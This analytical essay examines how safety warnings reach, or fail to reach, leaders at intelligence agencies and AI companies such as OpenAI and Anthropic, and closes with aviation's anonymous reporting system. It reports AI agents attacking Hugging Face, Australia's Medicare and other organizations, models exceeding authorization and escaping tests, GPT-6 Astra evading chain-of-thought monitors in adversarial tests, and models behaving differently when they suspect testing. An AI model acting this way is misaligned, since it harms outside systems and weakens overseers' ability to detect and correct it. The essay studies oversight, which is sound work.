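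The memorandum became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. That month the New York Times reported emails in which her acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The emails are direct evidence of an attempt to change a judgment, but not of the reason for the dismissals.

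After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the attack had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in this judgment, and the White House called it wrong. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years.

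On 22 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence but did not explain what caused it. Hegseth removed two admirals with other duties at the same time, so the assessment may not have been the only reason, or a reason at all.

Everybody involved claims to oppose politicization. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) describes the rule against slipping political opinions into factual analysis as one that everyone accepts in principle. Gabbard's explanation would be a good one if the council's analysts had broken that rule, but showing that they did would require evidence that they slanted the Venezuela judgment. No published inquiry appears to have tested her explanation or Hegseth's.

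An analyst who has seen two unwelcome assessments followed by dismissals may write the next one more cautiously, without being asked and without knowing the true reason for the dismissals. The woman at a financial firm who stayed silent had likewise only seen a colleague get a harsh answer.

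## How a test result becomes a safety claim by an AI company's leader

Readers can compare the secret and public versions of the Iraq estimate because the US government later declassified much of the secret one. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep private much of what their leaders read before a release, but they publish their rules on who assesses a model and who approves it. OpenAI has described one unwelcome finding about its model GPT-6 Astra in several public documents, so readers can compare the wording.

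### Who advises and who decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. It sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it must also limit the risks during development.

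OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews two reports, one of them on the model's safeguards. The group judges how much risk remains and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. Its members are OpenAI leaders from different departments, but as a group they can only advise. OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can also delay a major release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

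In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the process more loosely. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release, but these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. "May" could mean that some decisions bypass the group, or it could just be loose wording in a public post. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

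Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system card for each new model. Other employees, and usually outside experts, then look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and their feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two make the decision.

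| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Employees and usually outside experts, who comment on the draft |
| Who decides | Top leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The board's part | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a major release | Gets the decision, the report and the internal feedback afterwards; sometimes must approve the report |

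Anthropic also sends these documents to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. Employees' feedback goes with the report, so the chief executive and the board can read the objections as well as the conclusion. This should make it harder for employees' doubts to get lost, although the board normally reads them after the decision.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so may end up judging whether the argument played a major enough role to require the board's approval.

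Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report and shows the full one to at least 200 employees, who can tell whether the public version leaves out something important. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly summary of these anonymous reports, and prompt notice if Anthropic confirms a breach that seriously affects safety.

### Where a finding can weaken

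A company's choice of tests limits what its leaders can learn. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something outside its permitted target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

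The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, studied a similar problem in simulations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is hard to interpret because Astra sometimes suspected that it was in a simulation. Still, an executive who had seen only OpenAI's own test could think the problem was solved.

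Managers then have to turn numbers into phrases such as "low risk" or "cannot rule out". OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agents. A monitor looked for behavior that was part of a broader harmful plan and found none. One manager might reasonably call that "low risk". Another might write, "We cannot rule out harmful plans," because at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1 in 18,000 similar tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

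"Low" can also mean low compared with something else. Anthropic recognizes this danger in its policy and promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Threshold wording does not always weaken a finding. OpenAI first wrote that Astra "might reach" the Critical level for cyberattacks. After more tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model "meets" the threshold.

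The summary leaves out more detail. In the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior by Astra, such as getting around security controls, and 73 by Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the system card, reports this as "roughly half as many flags". That is accurate but omits the absolute rate, which for Astra is about 630 flags per million tasks. Some flags may be false alarms, and a decision-maker would need to know the number of flags to ask how many are.

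In the launch post, the finding appears alongside advertising. The post begins by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that a model does what people intend. It lists six measures of alignment at the end, but gives scores for other companies' models on only one, a test of safe computer use, where Astra did better than three of Anthropic's models. The post therefore gives much less support for the claim that Astra leads the world than for the claim that it is better aligned than Sol.

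### What OpenAI wrote about monitoring Astra

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI uses other AI models as monitors to read this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well these monitors can detect what a model is doing. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, the monitors have less evidence to examine.

OpenAI ran ordinary tests, in which it did nothing to encourage Astra to hide anything, and adversarial tests, in which it tried to get the model to evade the monitors. In the ordinary tests, monitors given only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. Monitors given only its actions did better, but those given both generally did worse. The adversarial tests also showed a decline.

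OpenAI published the system card, the safety overview and the launch announcement at the release on 3 September 2026.

| Document or speaker | Key phrase | What it conveys about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| System card, monitoring section | "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" | A decline in both kinds of test, and a warning about future models |
| Safety overview, fifth of seven points | "monitorability has decreased" | A decline, "largely" from adversarial tests |
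| Launch announcement, near the end | "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring" | A decline that seems to come only from adversarial tests |
| Short announcement on OpenAI's forum | "most intelligent and aligned model in the world" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | "most aligned model ever" | Nothing |
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough | A problem for the whole industry |

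All three main documents include the warning, but it became weaker. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that if later models declined in the same way, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehavior with its current monitoring. The safety overview replaces this with "we take the trend seriously", but still says that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to.

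The softening begins in the system card itself. Its monitoring section reports the decline in ordinary tests but also describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations". That description may refer mainly to the results on evading monitors, in which case it is fair. The launch announcement leaves out "largely", so a reader would think the decline appeared only when somebody told Astra to hide. Accounts of the Second Sight report on Horizon dropped "so far", which likewise turned a partial statement into a complete one.

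The short forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, links to the system card but doesn't mention monitoring. A week later, OpenAI repeated the claim that Astra was the world's most aligned model in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for businesses. In an interview after the launch, Altman said OpenAI had "set a new standard with this model", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

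Pachocki was much less reassuring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes an essay in which he doubted that any company could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It also quotes his colleagues Tomek Korbak, who was "deeply worried" by the trend, and Micah Carroll, who called the decrease important, "especially under adversarial evaluation". Carroll's qualification, though made in a social media post, matched the system card more closely than the launch announcement did.

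Journalists noticed the warning too. The day after the release, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) added in its headline that the model "admits it is better at hiding". That is harsher than the evidence supports, because most of the decline in the ordinary tests came from Astra writing less, and OpenAI did not regard the decline as proof of deliberate concealment.

### How a leader could sincerely make a false claim

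Suppose an executive prepares for an interview by reading only the launch announcement. She could sincerely say, "Our monitors work as well as ever unless somebody tells the model to hide." The ordinary tests contradict this, but nobody would have lied to her. The announcement's writers had a few sentences to summarize a long technical section, and they linked to it. She would have received the warning in softened form, the second of the four states.

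The same could happen inside the company before a launch. A tester finds that monitors miss more misbehavior than they used to, and the tester's manager adds, correctly, that the worst results came from adversarial tests. A summary for the leadership says that the model is better aligned overall and that research on monitoring continues. If the chief executive has already told investors or reporters to expect a safer model, everyone who edits the summary can guess what she would like to hear. She might then conclude that the company can detect misbehavior as reliably as before.

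A summary can also hide how two findings depend on each other. OpenAI said it released Astra despite the decline in monitorability because the model was better aligned. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading the model's reasoning. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so OpenAI searched the reasoning for signs of suspicion. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is good evidence if Astra writes down its suspicions, but if it writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does, more of its suspicions could have gone unnoticed.

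This doesn't cancel the improvement, because other tests measured Astra's behavior directly, but it does mean that a leader shouldn't treat "better aligned" and "harder to monitor" as separate findings that offset each other. The safety overview lists them as points three and five without explaining how they are connected.

All of this is inference, because the public has not seen what the Safety Advisory Group recommended on Astra, what the leadership read or what the board's committee discussed. The published documents show how OpenAI's wording changed on its way to the public, not whether the results were distorted on their way to its leaders. Altman could have read the full results weeks before anyone wrote the announcement. His claim isn't clearly false either, since OpenAI's own tests support the view that Astra is its best-aligned model. But listeners may take "most aligned" to mean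 safe, when it only means that Astra did better than earlier models.

### Leaders who read the results themselves

There is a good case that upward distortion matters less at AI companies than it did at General Motors or the Post Office. Their leaders often have technical training and can read a test report without a manager to interpret it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". He almost certainly understood the significance of Astra's results. He also discussed the problem publicly with critics. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

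OpenAI published its unwelcome finding on the day it released the model, and its employees repeated it under their own names. The Post Office, by contrast, kept Deloitte's observation about remote access to a small group. OpenAI also paused training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Technical training has limits. Columbia's managers relied on someone whose expertise was in the wrong part of the shuttle. A chief executive may understand how a model works but not have studied the monitors, and may have dozens of other results to read that week. Pachocki's knowledge also doesn't show what Altman knew.

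If OpenAI's leaders read the full results, softened reports cannot explain their decision. They would have known about the decline and released Astra anyway because they judged its better alignment to be enough. In the system card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" and explains in the next sentence why it was still confident about releasing the model, which supports this reading for the company as a whole.

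By the end of 2026 the finding had reached OpenAI's leaders. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI systems may become, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor its models. OpenAI linked this focus to its finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal doesn't show whether Altman already knew this in September, when he called Astra a new standard.

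## Warnings inside AI companies from 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about warnings inside AI companies comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs, and from a few internal messages that reporters have seen. An email to an executive or a resignation in protest leaves a record, but a team lead's decision not to mention a test result does not. The known episodes therefore probably overrepresent cases in which leaders heard a warning.

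### What OpenAI's board heard from its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. He returned five days later because of pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025).

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors relied mainly on him for information about the company and that he had withheld some of it for years. She said they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

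If she is right, the information was lost between the chief executive and the directors, as it was at the Countess of Chester Hospital. The directors would then belong in the first two of the four states, never told or told in softened form. Her account doesn't show whether Altman knew everything his staff knew or passed on mistaken information that he believed.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, replied that a law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products. That conclusion is about why the directors removed Altman and doesn't settle whether he kept things from them, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without thinking that any product is dangerous. The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders have only the company's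 summary. Critics of the Valukas report on General Motors could read the report itself and identify what it left out.

Toner had reasons of her own to criticize Altman, since she lost her seat when he came back and had already clashed with him over an academic paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Her ChatGPT example may also be less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI released the product as a "research preview", which a chief executive could honestly have thought too minor to bring to the board. The board also had another insider, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, who voted to remove Altman, as NZ Herald notes. If the directors did not know how the safety processes were working, Sutskever was in a good position to find out.

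### Staff who told OpenAI's leaders and lost the argument

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company designs its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff that April but did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo.

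Because Aschenbrenner wrote directly to OpenAI's directors, no manager could soften his warning on the way. The company later disputed his description of its security, which would put its leaders in the third state, where they are told plainly but are not convinced. Outsiders know too little about OpenAI's security in 2023 to judge whether the leaders were right.

Jan Leike's complaint is easier to classify because it had already reached OpenAI's leadership. He and Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point.

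In mid-2023 OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The promise covered four years and the team lasted less than one, so OpenAI still had time to keep the promise. But if the New Yorker's figures are right, softened reports do not explain the gap, because the leaders themselves decided how to divide the company's computing power.

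In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or else lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their wealth. Altman wrote that he had not known this was happening and should have. Vox then published documents from 2023, bearing his signature, that gave the company power over former employees' equity. Executives sign long documents they have not read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew, but it does mean the information had been put in front of him in some form. OpenAI dropped the threat, which had given the people most likely to describe ignored warnings a strong reason to keep quiet. That June, nine current and former employees publicly accused the company of recklessness and secrecy.

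### The emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the story, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

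Reporters saw the messages, so this account does not depend only on people's memories. The reply is the most useful part because it shows that the executives had read the warning and had a reason for setting it aside. It was about the schedule and did not contradict what the employees had said about the monitoring, which suggests that the executives were willing to go ahead anyway.

But the story does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The warning may therefore have stopped just below the chief executive, as the warning about General Motors' ignition switch stopped with three vice presidents. If so, Altman could have sincerely told an interviewer that the tests were safe,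 though he would have been the one who left security to others.

The decision can look worse in hindsight. The employees had warned about thin monitoring but, as far as the story shows, had not predicted that the models would attack another company. Somebody probably thinks the monitoring is inadequate before most releases, and reporters look for those emails only after something goes wrong. More monitoring might not have stopped the attack, but it could have revealed it sooner. Both employees are anonymous, and the Times disclosed in its story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

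OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and needed to move faster. He did not dispute the emails in the comments the Times printed. His claim that the company took concerns seriously is hard to reconcile with the emails, but a spokesman normally repeats what colleagues have told him, as General Motors' dealers did when they sold used cars as "certified".

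Security researchers outside OpenAI described similar treatment. In July, researchers at a firm called Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. In a channel that both sides could read, Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers. John and colleagues found the same dislike of messengers in their experiments. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

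In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private conversations. The report sat in OpenAI's official program for such reports until Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. Most people who find a flaw do not have friends at the company to contact when the official program fails.

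### Attacks that companies discovered late

Sometimes leaders didn't know about a problem because nobody at the company did. The Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June 2026 | August (OpenAI) | September, when the Australian government heard |
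| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Breaches of three organizations during tests of Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | By 30 July (Anthropic) | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's account of the incident, published in August 2026, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

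Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack, no manager had a warning to soften or withhold. A chief executive who said at the time that the tests were under control would then have been in the first state, never told, but not because anyone had distorted the news on its way up.

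Earlier decisions might explain it instead, because executives who turned down requests for better monitoring also made themselves less likely to hear about an attack. NASA's managers did the same when they called off the photographs of Columbia's wing. The comparison with OpenAI holds only if better monitoring would have caught the agents. It might have, because in a review after the September failure, OpenAI found other cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had detected at the time.

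By its own account, OpenAI did not know of the Medicare intrusion for about two months, so no one there could report it upward. People at the company knew by August, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The company may have needed those weeks to establish what had happened, but Australian officials could not respond in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so at least some employees knew about the intrusion before Altman praised the new model in interviews. It isn't clear from the dates whether he knew.

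Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI's finding may have prompted other companies to search their records. If so, leaders at several companies learned about their own models' behavior because of bad news about a competitor's models.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on 8 October. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

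OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It attributed them to a "breach of trust". The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

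The researchers described three different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI gave his way of communicating with METR as the reason for firing him, without further details, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter explains that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.
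- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to the news site The Information about a possible new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They had heard a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said nobody had ever asked them about it.

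OpenAI has not said which policies they broke or how, so nobody outside can check its account against theirs. It may have good reasons for this, since employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal. Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI could have had clear rules about confidential information, while Korbak could have believed that an unprecedented investigation called for closer contact with METR than the rules normally allowed. According to the letter, the company was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along. This could excuse a mistake, and it also makes it more plausible that OpenAI and Korbak understood the limits differently.

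Korbak lost his job within weeks of saying publicly that the decline in monitoring of GPT-6 Astra worried him. The timing doesn't show that he lost it for speaking out. But whoever is right, colleagues who don't know the true reason may see the timing and decide to say less to METR or to their own managers. OpenAI could reduce their fear without revealing anything about the three by setting out how its employees may work with outside safety organizations, as the three asked it to do.

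Their letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favor, from people with good reason to be critical. They wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. The two employees in the Times story said that executives had brushed their questions aside or acted on them too slowly. Both accounts could be true if staff could speak freely but executives could ignore what they said. The problem before October would then have been the deaf effect, and the dismissals could also lead staff to stay silent.

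If Balesni talked to board members and top executives about protecting companies' ability to monitor models, those people knew that this ability was at risk. The letter doesn't give the dates of these conversations, so they could have happened after the release of Astra.

### The resignation of the person who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon after the dismissals, was unusually well placed to see how test results became public claims. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

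Robinson accused the company of rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He traced its approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Leaders with this attitude can read an accurate account of a fault and still approve the release, because they expect somebody to fix it in time. Robinson's published complaint was not that executives received a rosier version of the test results than the testers wrote, though he would have been among the people most likely to notice if that had happened regularly.

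Project managers in the software studies similarly kept quiet about problems they thought they could still solve. According to Robinson, the optimism at OpenAI extended to iterative deployment, the company's method of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that advanced AI needs the sort of precautions used in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers try to prevent failures that would be too harmful to learn from by trial and error.

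His criticism is limited evidence of what leaders knew. He wrote after leaving, and the essay gives his judgment of the culture without recording who received which result and when. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that OpenAI was moving too fast for this to work. When people who believe this resign, the company loses some of those most willing to give its leaders bad news.

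OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not say what had happened or why he was leaving. The letter could describe warnings that leaders overruled, or only the ordinary difficulty of living up to one's principles, so it is too vague to show which of the four states anyone was in.

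### A survey in which 82% of AI workers admitted to silence

Most accounts of silence at AI companies come from OpenAI and from people prominent enough for journalists to quote. A survey could in principle show how common silence is among everyone else. In October 2026, Mousicos reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

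Movchan Agency, a communications agency, ran the survey. The number of respondents and how the agency found them are unknown, and this matters more than the exact percentage. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. If 20% of them answer a survey on the subject but only 2% of the other 700 do, the agency will hear from 60 people who kept quiet and 14 who did not. It will then report that 81% of AI workers stay silent, when the true figure is 30%.

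The agency may also have an interest in the result, since it advises companies on communication and many of those surveyed said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. The question covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so the 82% would include somebody who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales figure for a chatbot.

The figure seems plausible, since it is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in other industries, but the similarity gives no reason to think that AI companies are unusually bad. Equity may matter more in AI than elsewhere, because employees at fast-growing companies can have most of their wealth in shares they have not yet received. The exit agreements of 2024 show that OpenAI employees once had good reason to fear losing that wealth.

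Nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed thought their own company overstated what its AI could do. This comes closer to measuring the gap between leaders' claims and employees' beliefs, though it concerns capability, not safety. About three-quarters did not report this view, even though the survey may have attracted discontented workers.

AIWI, an independent nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has designed a better survey, which is anonymous and approved by the ethics board at Coventry University. People can skip any question, including which company they work for. This makes it safer to answer, but if many people leave out their employer, researchers will be unable to compare companies.

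Public protest is another rough guide to how many employees will speak up. The dismissed researchers wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But an employee who signs with hundreds of others may still hesitate to tell a vice president, alone in a meeting, that next week's launch should wait.

### The model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026, the day before the Times published its story about the emails, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had planned to release it to the public in October.

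In this case testers found a problem, researchers raised it, and people with the power to stop the release did so. None of the four states applies, because the leaders made no false claim. The case is the best evidence against the idea that bad results at OpenAI never reach the top, or that its leaders always go ahead after hearing them. A company gives something up when it holds back a finished model, so doing so is more convincing than a statement that it takes safety seriously.

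The executives who answered the emails earlier that year had put the schedule first. Between the two decisions, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a week before the announcement another of its models had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models. Its leaders may have learned from these failures to take researchers' warnings more seriously, or they may equally have calculated that another public incident would now harm the company more than a delay. Either motive would explain the September decision, but only the first is likely to last once journalists and regulators lose interest.

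OpenAI announced that it was holding back the model at about the same time as it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A tester could have concluded that a warning can stop a launch, or that people who work on warnings can lose their jobs. The next tester with a bad result would have both examples in mind when deciding how strongly to word the report.

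## What has been tried to get bad news to the top

Some organizations let testers take a warning to someone outside the chain of management if their managers might soften it. American aviation has had such a channel since 1976. Organizations have also tried sending leaders the original evidence and changing what leaders ask for. Since October 2026, AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators desks in their offices.

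### Reporting to an agency that cannot punish

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United shared the warning only within the company, so TWA's pilots missed it, whether or not anyone had softened it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's certificate, started a safety reporting program in May 1975. Few people want to describe their mistakes to the agency that punishes them, and since April 1976 the reports have gone to NASA instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send them. Two experienced analysts read each report within five working days, and one may call the sender to clarify something. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the report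 that has the sender's name on it and returns it as proof of filing. It removes all other identifying details and destroys the original.

If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. This waiver excludes accidents, crimes, events that show a lack of competence, and pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Federal regulations also bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, according to NASA (2016).

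The waiver works much like the payment for early bad news in Levitt and Snyder's model, since the person who reports benefits. But it covers only slips, and many warnings inside companies are about deliberate decisions. The General Motors engineer who approved the weak ignition switch knew that it had failed its supplier's tests, so a rule like the FAA's would probably not have protected him.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that people were skeptical of ASRS at first. It credits ASRS reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps pilots from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, and with clearer wording when controllers give permission to land. These successes are plausible, but nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without ASRS.

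NASA's own examples are more modest. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised to correct them. Both problems were cheap to fix, and no executive's launch depended on denying them. A warning that would delay a product for months faces much more resistance.

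The number of reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching increase in the danger of flying. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on the number of reports, because people choose whether to file. The waiver gives them a reason to file that is unrelated to how serious the danger was.

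The protections that persuade people to report also make it harder to act on what they say. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, an official who wants to know more cannot go back to the pilot. An older paper, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports that the FAA and NASA had evaluated the program and found that its alerts needed improvement. The paper names the limits set by immunity and confidentiality as a main obstacle.

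### California's rules for AI employees

California's SB 53 requires some AI developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must provide the channel. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute.

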